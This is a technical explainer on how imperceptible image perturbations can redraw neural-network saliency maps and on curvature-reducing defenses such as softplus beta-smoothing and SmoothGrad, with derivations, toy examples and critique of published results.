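# Curvature reduction and gradient smoothing as defenses for saliency maps

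## Why a small change to an image can redraw its saliency map

A saliency map shows which parts of an input matter to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, it gives each pixel a score, and people read the high-scoring pixels as the evidence behind the prediction. A doctor might compare a scan with its map before acting on a diagnosis. In 2017 researchers showed that someone can change an image too slightly for the eye to notice and get a very different map, even though the prediction stays the same. One family of defenses makes the gradient used to compute the map change less between similar images. Some of these defenses smooth the network's activation functions or penalize high curvature during training, and others average the map over noisy copies of the image.

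### The gradient as an explanation

A network gives the class it predicts a score g(x), where x is the list of pixel values. The saliency map is the input gradient ∇g(x), which gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) reasoned that if the score were linear, w·x + b, the size of each weight in w would be a natural measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but its first-order Taylor expansion around any image is linear, and the weights of that expansion are the gradient. A single backward pass computes the gradient.

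These maps do carry information about the image. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in the 2013 challenge on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. Their method had an error of 46.4% without training on object positions, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which was trained on them.

Several other methods start from the same idea. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, which for a linear model gives the pixel's exact contribution. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, such as an all-black one, to the input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) redistributes the output's relevance backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to activations and weights.

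### A map that is constant in pieces

A linear approximation holds only near x, and for common networks it holds only very near. Most of the classifiers in this literature use the ReLU activation, max(0, z). A ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is off and passes its input through unchanged when it is on. With the set of active neurons fixed, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so it reduces to a linear function. All the inputs that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, and the gradient is the same everywhere inside that region. At the boundary a neuron switches and the gradient jumps, while the output stays continuous. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant.

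For a neuron with input z, the distance from an image to the point where the neuron switches is |z| / ‖∇z‖. The smallest such distance over all neurons is how far the image can move before it reaches the edge of its region, and the gradient cannot change within that distance. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, computed it for a four-layer network with 98% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The 10,000 test images lay in 10,000 different regions, and their distances to the nearest boundary had a median of 0.0006 and a maximum of 0.0091. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that the average distance to the nearest boundary in their fully connected MNIST networks stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training, where n is the number of neurons. A line through input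 space crossed roughly n regions.

Region size depends partly on training. Lee and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the boundaries away from the data, and the median margin rose about fifteenfold, to 0.0092, at the same accuracy. That is still small, and the margin measures only the distance at which the gradient starts to change. Crossing one boundary flips one neuron among hundreds or thousands and may barely alter the map, so redrawing the map normally takes many crossings whose effects add up.

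The smallest case in which they do add up has two neurons. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use the network

g(x) = relu(w₁·x) + relu(w₂·x), with w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (1, −1)/√2,

on inputs with two features, x = (x₁, x₂). Where x₂ is negative and larger in size than x₁, only the second neuron is on, and the gradient is w₂. Where x₂ is positive and larger in size than x₁, only the first is on, and the gradient is w₁. In the wedge between, where x₁ exceeds the size of x₂, both are on and the gradient is w₁ + w₂ = (√2, 0).

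The gradient can turn by a right angle while the output stays at a small value c. A path that does this starts in the lower region and follows the line x₁ − x₂ = √2·c to the point (c/√2, −c/√2), where the first neuron switches on. It then runs straight up through the wedge, because g = √2·x₁ there and x₂ has no influence. At (c/√2, c/√2) the second neuron switches off and the path enters the upper region. The gradient turns by 45 degrees at each of these two points, changing from w₂ to w₁ overall. The points are √2·c apart, so with c = 0.01 a move of just over 0.014 is enough for the full turn.

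In this example, the change people see also depends on how they draw the map. If they keep the signs, the second feature's score changes from −0.71 to +0.71 between the two ends of the path. Most heatmaps use absolute values, which make the maps at the two ends look identical. Only the map in the wedge then looks different, because it gives the second feature a score of zero.

### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

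*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an attribution attack as a perturbation of bounded size that makes the saliency map dissimilar to the original without changing the predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced the first such attacks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Their top-k attack lowers the scores of the k pixels that originally scored highest, and their mass-center attack moves the map's center of mass as far as it can. Both take up to 300 small steps, change no pixel by more than ε, and keep the most damaging image that still has its original label. Neither specifies what the new map should highlight. A third attack raises the scores inside a chosen area, and in one example it moved the focus from a truck to the cloud above it.

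On 512 ImageNet photographs and a SqueezeNet classifier, the top-k and mass-center attacks disturbed the saliency maps far more than random changes of the same size did. Even when Ghorbani and colleagues shifted every pixel up or down at random by ε = 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Of the three methods they attacked, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb, but the attacks still changed its maps.

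Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choosing. Let h(x) be the map of image x and hᵗ the target map. The attack looks for an altered image x_adv that minimizes

‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖².

Here g is the network's full output, the scores for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. The attack minimizes this loss by gradient descent on x_adv, clipping the pixels to their valid range after each step.

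To minimize the first term by gradient descent, the attacker needs the derivative of the map. This is the second derivative of the network, which is zero wherever it exists in a ReLU network. The attack therefore uses a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. The attacker then tests the finished image on the original ReLU network.

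Dombrowski and colleagues tested six explanation methods on the image classifier VGG-16: the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. (The last two are variants of the backward pass.) For each method, they manipulated 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images, taking each target map from a second random image. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, so a photograph of a dog could produce the map of a cat. No classifications changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. Results for the gradient map were comparable on three other architectures.

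This success is against undefended maps, with an attacker who can compute derivatives through the network. Under those conditions it is about as complete as such a result can be, and later work has not solved the problem. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes sensitivity to small input changes as a common problem of attribution methods, and *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) studies the question in vision-language models, which process images and text together. Attacks that alter the model's weights instead of the image are a different threat, with different defenses.

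Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The two maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two points, so they don't take the difference as evidence that the gradient is a bad explanation method. On this view, a defender can either train a network that has less curvature or replace the map with one that no longer describes the network's exact behavior at a point. The second option could reduce fidelity, meaning how well the map describes the model whose predictions people use.

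### How far the gradient can move

Both courses rest on one inequality. Suppose first that g has second derivatives everywhere, and collect them in the input Hessian H, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j says how fast the score of pixel i changes as pixel j changes. Take any path x(t) from the original image x to the altered image x + δ, with t running from 0 to 1. Adding up the changes in the gradient along the path gives

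∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x) = ∫ H(x(t)) x′(t) dt.

The length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths, and the length of H x′ is at most ‖H‖ times the length of x′. If ‖H‖ never exceeds some value H* along the path, it follows that

‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ H* · L,

where L is the length of the path. Dombrowski and colleagues derive the bound in this form in their 2020 paper, with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) as ‖H‖. It replaces an earlier version, stated in terms of principal curvatures, that applied only to paths on which the output stays exactly constant. Any path will do, so one can choose the straight line, and then L is simply the size of the perturbation.

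A ReLU network has no finite H*, because its Hessian is zero inside every region and undefined on the boundaries, the only places where the gradient changes. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore treat the second derivative of ReLU as a spike of zero width and unit area, so that each crossing adds a finite jump to the integral. In the two-neuron example, the jumps are +w₁ when the first neuron switches on and −w₂ when the second switches off. Their sum, w₁ − w₂, equals the final map minus the first.

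An attacker can choose any perturbation small enough to go unnoticed, so the defender can only lower H*, and every defense in this family does this. Softplus rounds off the kinks in ReLU, which makes the Hessian finite. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, which helps because the size of the Hessian is bounded by a product of the network's weights and the curvature of its activations. Other defenses penalize the Hessian or its largest eigenvalue directly, or limit the curvature of each layer by design. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, which gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of g that has less curvature than g.

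The inequality limits absolute curvature, the size of the Hessian, but the pattern a viewer sees in the map depends on relative curvature, the Hessian's size divided by the gradient's. Dividing the network's output by ten shrinks both the Hessian and the gradient tenfold, so an attack distorts the pattern exactly as much as before. Ghorbani and colleagues already worked with a relative quantity in 2017. For a model with a single nonlinearity applied to w·x, they showed that a perturbation of fixed size per pixel can change the saliency scores by a fraction that grows with the number of pixels. Consistent with this, they found large ImageNet photographs easier to attack than the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

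### Measuring the change

Four measures of similarity recur in the experiments. For two maps u and v, the Pearson correlation coefficient is

PCC = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²),

where ū and v̄ are the average scores. It equals 1 when the maps are identical up to scale and offset, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Cosine distance, 1 − u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), ignores scale but not offset, and it is 0 for maps that point the same way and 1 for maps at a right angle, such as the two ends of the two-neuron path. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares means, variances and covariance inside small windows, 7 by 7 pixels in the 2020 study, and averages the results, so it responds to local texture. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common.

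How much a saliency map appears to have changed can depend on the measure. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that the random pixel shifts that cut top-1,000 overlap below 30% hardly altered the maps' overall shape. A thousand pixels are only about 2% of an ImageNet picture, so small disturbances easily change which pixels rank in the top 1,000. Of the measures the researchers tried, the shift in a map's center of mass agreed best with the changes people perceived.

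The size of the change depends even more on how the perturbation is chosen. Random noise is the mildest test. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by Hδ, and if δ points in a random direction, the typical size of that change is ‖H‖‖δ‖/√d, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm and d is the number of input values. An attacker can instead pick the direction in which the Hessian acts most strongly. When one direction dominates, the attack changes the gradient √d times as much as noise of the same size, a factor of about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attack. The distinction is easy to miss in the literature, since Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) call their images "adversarially perturbed" although the perturbation is random Gaussian noise.

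A harder test is to compute the defended map on an image made to attack the undefended map. This fairly models an attacker who does not know about the defense or who wants to save effort, since attacking the plain gradient takes much less computation than attacking an average over many noisy copies of the image. Such attacks carry over to some extent. Wang and colleagues perturbed 200 ImageNet images to attack their plain gradient maps and found that the perturbations also disturbed the Integrated Gradients maps and, to a lesser extent, the SmoothGrad maps.

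In the hardest test, the attacker targets the defended map directly by replacing h in the loss with the smoothed map. Dombrowski and colleagues also ran this test in 2019, because an attacker who knew about the smoothing could try it.

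## Replacing ReLU with softplus only when the explanation is computed

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a defense that needs no training in the same paper that introduced their attack. They copy the trained network, keep every weight, and replace each ReLU in the copy with a softplus with a small β. The original network still makes the prediction, and the copy is used to compute the saliency map. They call this β-smoothing and recommend a β of around one.

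### One neuron under softplus

The first two derivatives of softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), are

softplus′(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx)),

softplus″(x) = β / (exp(βx/2) + exp(−βx/2))².

The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at x = 0, where the second derivative reaches its maximum of β/4. ReLU's slope also rises from 0 to 1, but in a single jump. About 90% of softplus's rise occurs between −3/β and 3/β, so a smaller β makes the rise more gradual.

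Take one neuron with weight 1 and move its input from −0.05 to 0.05:

| Activation | Slope at −0.05 | Slope at 0.05 | Change in slope | Output at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.025 | 0.69 |

At β = 100 the neuron behaves almost like a ReLU, while at β = 1 the same move of 0.1 changes its slope only a fortieth as much. The second derivative is at most β/4, so the slope can change by at most β/4 times the distance moved. This bound is 0.25 at β = 10 and 0.025 at β = 1, both very close to the true changes. At β = 100 the bound is 2.5, which is not useful because the slope can't change by more than 1.

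How much a given β smooths also depends on the size of the neuron's input. Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the ReLU network's output unchanged, but makes the layer in the softplus copy behave as if its β were ten times larger. This is because softplus with parameter β applied to 10x, divided by 10, equals softplus with parameter 10β applied to x. A β that works well in one network may therefore smooth another far too much or hardly at all.

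### A bound on how far the map can turn

The theorem behind β-smoothing is the earlier, principal-curvature version of the Hessian bound. It concerns the normalized gradient, n(x) = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖, which keeps the relative scores of the pixels and discards their overall size. Let p and p₀ be two nearby images on which a softplus network gives the same output. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

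Images that share one output value form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient at any image is perpendicular to that surface. If the map changes while the output stays constant, the surface must bend. Its principal curvatures measure how fast the perpendicular turns along each of the surface's main directions. On a sphere of radius r, they all have size 1/r. λ_max is the largest principal curvature in absolute value anywhere in the neighborhood, and d is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from p₀ to p that stays on the surface. The first inequality bounds the total turn by the fastest rate of turning times the distance traveled.

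To get the second inequality, Dombrowski and colleagues first bound the input Hessian. Differentiating the network twice gives one term for each layer, and each term contains the second derivative of that layer's softplus, which supplies the factor β. The slopes are at most 1, so only the weights remain. For a network with three layers of weights W₁, W₂ and W₃, the Hessian's size is at most β times

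‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖‖W₃‖ + ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖²‖W₃‖ + ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖²‖W₃‖²,

where each norm is again the Frobenius norm. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. If that length never falls below some value a, C is the sum above divided by a. The theorem therefore limits relative curvature.

This guarantee is weak in practice because C multiplies the weights of all layers together. Consider a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output neuron, where every neuron's weight vector has length 1. The layers' norms are 10, 10 and 1, which makes C 21,000. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so with β = 1 and a gradient whose length never falls below 1, the theorem rules out nothing once the image has moved by more than 0.0001. Using the exact maximum of β/4, as Dombrowski and colleagues did in 2020, raises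 this distance only to 0.0004.

The theorem also fails wherever the gradient vanishes, since a is then zero and C is infinite. Where the gradient is nonzero, a still changes with β because it depends on the softplus network. The bound is therefore proportional to β, as Dombrowski and colleagues describe it, only if the smallest gradient stays the same length as β falls.

The distance d is also a problem because it is measured along the surface, and it can be much longer than the straight-line distance that an attacker keeps small. If the surface folds back on itself, two images on opposite sides of the fold can be almost identical but joined only by a long path, along which the map can change direction. The theorem also uses a surface on which the softplus copy's output is constant, whereas the attacker holds the ReLU network's output constant. These two surfaces can differ when β is small.

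Dombrowski and colleagues considered only movement along the surface because they objected to other researchers' proposal to limit how fast the explanation can change in any direction. Under such a limit, they argue, the explanation would barely change even when a small perturbation greatly changes the output, though it ought to show why the output changed. The objection has merit, but it also applies to β-smoothing, because the proof begins by bounding the whole Hessian, and softplus rounds off every kink, whichever direction the image crosses it in.

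The proof covers only layers of weights followed by softplus, so it also leaves out max pooling, which passes on only the largest of a small group of values. When a different value becomes the largest, the gradient jumps, just as it does when a ReLU switches. VGG-16, the network in the main experiments, contains five max-pooling layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) therefore replaces max pooling as well, using the log-sum-exp function (1/β) ln(Σ exp(βxᵢ)), a smooth version of the maximum. Softplus is the special case of this function with two values, 0 and x.

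### Recovering the original map

Because the bound is so loose, the case for β-smoothing depends on experiments. In the first, the attacker does not know about the defense. Dombrowski and colleagues took images they had already manipulated to distort the ReLU network's maps and recomputed the maps on softplus copies of the network with progressively smaller β. As β fell, the manipulated image's map became less correlated with the attacker's target map, as measured by PCC, and more correlated with the original image's map. Their examples show gradient and LRP maps under ReLU and under softplus with β = 5 and β = 0.8. They report that lowering β recovered the original map for all six explanation methods.

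This is good evidence that the defense works against an attacker who doesn't know about β-smoothing, but an attacker who does would be a harder test. The attacker here computed the perturbation on softplus copies that resembled the ReLU network. For every method except LRP, Dombrowski and colleagues increased β during the attack from 10 at the first step to 100 at the last, using β(t) = 10 · 10^(t/T), where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. A perturbation tuned to those values moves the image across many narrow bends in the softplus functions. At β = 0.8 each bend is more than ten times wider, so the same perturbation changes the gradient much less.

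### Attacking the smoothed map directly

Dombrowski and colleagues also ran 100 targeted attacks on each method's smoothed maps, with β = 0.8 in both the attack and the defended map. Because the softplus copy has proper second derivatives, the attacker could use the exact derivative of the map, apart from jumps at the pooling layers. The usual attack on a ReLU network has to approximate this derivative.

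With smoothing, the manipulated maps of all six methods matched their targets less closely on all three measures of similarity (PCC, SSIM and mean squared error), even though the attacks changed the images as much as attacks on undefended maps did, or slightly more. SmoothGrad gave about the same protection.

The size of the gain is harder to state because Dombrowski and colleagues give no average for the gradient map. They show a scatter plot with one marker per image, on axes that run from about 0.2 to 0.8. The markers lie clearly on the side where the smoothed map correlates less with the target. But the axes for the smoothed maps reach correlations of 0.75, so smoothing reduces the attacker's control without eliminating it.

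The attack on the smoothed gradient map also ran for fewer steps. According to their supplement, Dombrowski and colleagues gave it 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00025, compared with 1,500 at 0.001 for the plain gradient map and 1,500 at 0.003 for SmoothGrad. Learning rates are hard to compare across maps, since a smoother map may need a lower one, but some of the smoothed gradient map's apparent robustness could come from attacks that stopped too early. The LRP results are more convincing because those attacks had 1,500 steps at 0.0002 with and without smoothing, and the smoothed maps still matched their targets less well.

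An attack that fails within a fixed number of steps doesn't rule out a better one. *On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) evaluated several smoothing methods and found that they protect mainly against additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel. Attacks that combined additive and non-additive changes to the image could still manipulate the smoothed maps. Dombrowski and colleagues had tested only additive attacks.

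The protection at least takes little compute. A β-smoothed map needs one forward and one backward pass, the same as an ordinary gradient, while SmoothGrad needs both passes for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies. Dombrowski and colleagues plot runtimes of up to about a tenth of a second per map, so the saving matters mostly to someone who computes maps in bulk. The speed also helps an attacker, who must recompute the map at every step.

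### Which network the map describes

β-smoothing costs no accuracy, because the ReLU network still makes every prediction. The possible loss is in fidelity. A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues asked whether a map from a network with different activations still explains the original one, and suggested comparing the two maps on images that nobody had attacked. Strictly, the map is the exact gradient of a surrogate, a smoother function that stands in for the original model. Its fidelity depends on how closely the surrogate behaves like the ReLU network.

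Between the points (0, −0.014) and (0, 0.014), the gradient of the two-neuron ReLU network turns by a right angle, from (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0.71). In a softplus copy with β = 1, both neurons are about half on at both points, so the gradient barely changes, from (0.71, −0.004) to (0.71, 0.004).

So the copy's map is extremely stable, but it scores the second feature at almost zero, even though the ReLU network is exactly as sensitive to that feature as to the first at both points. The map is therefore wrong about what the ReLU network does at that particular input. One could still defend it as a fair summary of the wider neighborhood, where the second feature raises the output on one side and lowers it on the other.

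The supplement to Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 paper includes the comparison the reviewer wanted, a plot of the error between the ReLU network's gradient map and the softplus copy's map for a range of β. The maps agree closely at large β. As β shrinks to the values that give protection, the gradient maps become more similar to those of LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution.

That resemblance raises a concern. As Dombrowski and colleagues note in their 2020 paper, other researchers had tested explanation methods by randomizing a network's weights to see whether the maps changed. Some visually appealing maps hardly changed, and many methods that propagate relevance backwards failed the test. A smoothed map could look cleaner than the raw gradient but be less specific to the network, though the resemblance alone doesn't establish this.

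*Explaining Explanations* (2020) also replaces ReLU with softplus in trained networks, but does so to measure how pairs of features interact, which requires second derivatives that a ReLU network lacks. The paper could give readers a more optimistic impression of the defense, because it credits Dombrowski and colleagues with proving that the replacement barely changes the outputs or the maps. Their 2019 theorem bounds curvature and does not prove this. The claim is correct for large β, where softplus approaches ReLU, but a defender needs small β.

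In a deep network, even a moderate β can be too small for the softplus copy's map to resemble the ReLU map. Dombrowski and colleagues increased β from 10 to 100 when they attacked VGG-16, but the smaller values in that range were too low for DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers, so they used 30 to 300 instead. The β of around one recommended for defense is about a thirtieth of the lowest value they used on DenseNet-121.

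Two kinds of test favor the smoothed maps. One is pixel flipping, in which the tester replaces pixels in order of their scores and tracks the network's output. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output should fall quickly. Dombrowski and colleagues found that β-smoothed maps did better on this test than plain gradients and about as well as SmoothGrad. This suggests that smoothing can help identify which pixels matter when many of them change a lot. A plain gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it can do poorly on this test while measuring the network's local sensitivity exactly.

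The other test uses a metric called infidelity. It perturbs the input, uses the map to predict how much the output will change, and averages the squared error of that prediction. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* reports better infidelity scores after replacing ReLU with softplus and max pooling with log-sum-exp. Better scores are evidence that the map is faithful to the original ReLU network only if the outputs come from that network. A smoothed network is closer to linear, so its gradient will predict changes in its own output more accurately, whether or not the network resembles the original.

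Ajalloeian and colleagues found that smoothed maps were better than plain gradients in some settings and worse in others. Below some β, the maps certainly become useless. In a network built only from linear layers and softplus, the copy's gradient approaches one fixed map as β approaches zero, because the slope of each softplus becomes nearly the same for every image. Every image then gets the same map, so an attacker can't alter it, but it also gives no information about the individual prediction.

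### Why the error grows with depth

Softplus lies above ReLU everywhere. The gap is (1/β) ln(1 + exp(−β|x|)), which peaks at (ln 2)/β when x = 0. That maximum is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 100. The excess is harmless in a single neuron, but in a deep network every input to the next layer is too high. Positive weights turn the excess into an increase in the next layer's weighted sums and negative weights turn it into a decrease, and there is no reason for the two to cancel.

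A chain of L neurons, each with weight 1 and feeding the next, gives an exact formula. With ReLU, the whole chain computes max(0, x), however long it is. With softplus it computes

(1/β) ln(L + exp(βx)).

At x = 0 and β = 1, a chain of L softplus neurons outputs ln(L + 1), which is 2.83 for 16 neurons, while a ReLU chain outputs 0. This excess arises inside the chain and shifts the bend, so it changes the gradient, which a constant added to the final score would not do. The slope passes 1/2 at x = ln(L)/β instead of at zero. For 16 neurons and β = 1, that is x = 2.77. At an input of 1, the ReLU chain has slope 1 and the softplus chain has slope 0.15, which rises to 0.999 at β = 10.

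Real networks have weights of both signs and other layers in between, so the chain shows how the error arises but not how large it typically is. It also shows how a β that suits a shallow network can distort the map of a deeper one.

Hu and Balestriero (2025) encountered the same drift in *Curvature Tuning*, where they replace the activation functions of trained networks to improve accuracy on new data, without changing any weights. They observe that softplus alone shifts a unit's average output upward. In very deep models, this shift moves the decision boundary in a way that only retraining can repair. The Swish function, x / (1 + exp(−ηx)), also approaches ReLU as η grows, but it lies below ReLU and shifts the average downward. Hu and Balestriero therefore average softplus and Swish so that the two shifts largely offset each other.

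In β-smoothing, the drift can't cause a wrong prediction, because the softplus copy is used only to compute explanations. But the copy may choose a different class than the original network, and then the map explains a decision that the copy would not make. Checking for this requires no extra computation, because the forward pass used to produce the map also gives the copy's prediction.

Hu and Balestriero's results give some idea of how much a trained network's activation can be smoothed without lowering accuracy. They tested settings equivalent to a softplus β between 2 and 100 and kept the most accurate one. On ImageNet, with no retraining, the averaged activation raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.76% to 69.84%, at a setting equivalent to a β of about 17. They chose the setting on the test images, so such a small gain means little. No setting beat plain ReLU for the deeper ResNet-50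 and ResNet-152.

On 13 other datasets they trained a new final layer, which could compensate for part of the drift. ResNet-18's accuracy rose by a relative average of 3.0% with softplus alone and 3.5% with the averaged activation. The best softplus settings were equivalent, on average, to a β of about 12. None of these experiments measured saliency maps or used a β as low as the value of around one that Dombrowski and colleagues recommend. The results still suggest that preserving a network's behavior works best with much milder smoothing than protecting its maps does.

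*Curvature Tuning*, by Hu, Gamba and Balestriero, proves that a later version of the swap, which averages softplus and Swish, turns a ReLU network into a smooth function with bounded gradients and curvature while its weights stay fixed. The averaged activation could therefore also serve as the surrogate for a saliency map, with less drift than softplus but also less protection. Swish has a peak second derivative of η/2, twice that of softplus with β = η, so the average of the two peaks at 3β/8 instead of β/4. Keeping the same limit on each neuron's curvature would require lowering β by a third, which would bring back some of the drift.

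## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad keeps the ReLU network unchanged and averages its gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* to produce cleaner pictures, because raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. They suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the input and that much of the speckle is meaningless. The paper appeared a few months before Ghorbani and colleagues published the first attribution attacks.

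In one experiment, the input moved in a straight line from a photograph to a copy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, which a person could not tell apart from the original. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed substantially.

### The algorithm and its settings

To compute a SmoothGrad map of an image x, one draws n noise images ε₁, …, εₙ. Every value in them comes independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. One then adds each noise image to x, computes the gradient of the same class score at each noisy copy, and averages the results:

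h(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇g(x + εᵢ).

Users usually set the noise level σ as a share of the range between the image's smallest and largest pixel values. On the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues found that 10% to 20% gave sharp maps that kept the structure of the original image, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged these results by eye, partly on a random sample of 200 images, because they had no ground truth. Training the network on noisy images also made its maps cleaner, and the cleanest maps came from adding noise both during training and when computing the map.

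At these settings many noisy copies are not valid images. A black pixel, for example, falls below the allowed range in half of its copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such out-of-range samples and puts their share at up to 12.6%.

### The exact gradient of a blurred model

With unlimited copies, the average becomes an expected value, and this is the exact gradient of a different function. Define the blurred model as

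g_σ(x) = E[g(x + ε)],

where E averages over the Gaussian noise ε. Moving x by a small amount moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

∇g_σ(x) = E[∇g(x + ε)].

The kinks of a ReLU network, where the gradient is undefined, don't affect the average because a noisy copy lands exactly on one with probability zero. Wang and colleagues state this result as a convolution, where g_σ is g convolved with the Gaussian density. In two dimensions, image editors call this operation Gaussian blur. Here it smooths the network's output over the space of all images and does not blur the input image itself.

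In the two-neuron network from earlier, the plain gradient turns by 90 degrees between (0, −0.014) and (0, 0.014). With σ = 0.2, the blurred model's gradient turns by less than 5 degrees, from (0.71, −0.03) to (0.71, 0.03). As with β-smoothing, the explanation is stable because it describes a surrogate model instead of the original network.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives another formula for the same map. The expected score of pixel i is the covariance between that pixel's noise and the network's output, divided by σ². This is also the pixel's slope in a linear model fitted to the network's outputs on the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore agrees in expectation with a version of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for perturbed inputs. Unlike a plain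 gradient, which is the slope at one point, SmoothGrad gives the best linear summary of the network over a neighborhood about σ wide in every direction.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, read the method differently. They expanded the gradient at each noisy copy in a Taylor series around x and averaged the terms. The odd powers of the noise cancel, leaving

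h(x) ≈ ∇g(x) + (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂²∇g(x)/∂xⱼ² + terms in σ⁴, σ⁶ and so on.

Researchers who wrote SmoothGrad's output as a series concluded that the method does not smooth the gradient, because no term in the series corresponds to smoothing. Instead, it adds higher-order derivatives to the ordinary saliency map.

For a smooth network whose series converges, the two readings describe the same thing, since the series is the expansion of the blur. Suppose that the gradient along one direction is the wave sin(kx). Blurring multiplies it by exp(−σ²k²/2), which expands to

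1 − σ²k²/2 + σ⁴k⁴/8 − …

The smoothing comes from averaging the gradients over all the noisy copies, not from any single gradient. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, averaging shrinks a rapid wave in the gradient with σk = 2 to 14% of its height, where k is the wave's angular frequency, while a slow wave with σk = 0.2 keeps 98%.

The series fails for a ReLU network. All the higher derivatives are zero inside a linear region, so the series reduces to the plain gradient, even though noise that crosses into other regions changes the average. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable. The convolution formula does not need the missing derivatives, so it better describes the networks that people attack.

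### How the noise corresponds to softplus

For a single neuron, adding noise and replacing ReLU with softplus do almost the same thing. Averaging a ReLU's slope over noise gives the probability that the noisy input is positive, so the averaged slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the noise has density p_β, the second derivative of softplus with parameter β, this probability equals the slope of that softplus. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for the one-layer network g(x) = relu(w·x), averaging the gradient over such noise gives the gradient of a softplus network with parameter β/‖w‖. The parameter is divided by ‖w‖ because a longer weight vector amplifies the noise.

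The theorem is exact when the component of the noise along w has density p_β. Dombrowski and colleagues draw each pixel's noise independently from p_β and assume in their proof that the component along w has the same density. When w combines several pixels, this assumption would be exact for Gaussian noise but is only approximate for p_β.

The density p_β looks much like a Gaussian. Dombrowski and colleagues match the two with

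σ = ln 2 · √(2π) / β ≈ 1.74/β,

which they call a variance, although it is a standard deviation. With this choice, the two smoothed neurons have the same output at zero, where softplus gives (ln 2)/β and the blurred ReLU gives σ/√(2π).

Softplus and Gaussian noise give similar changes in slope for the neuron with weight 1 whose input moves from −0.05 to 0.05. Under softplus with β = 1, the slope changes by 0.025. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 1.74, the slope is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it rises from 0.4885 to 0.5115, a change of 0.023.

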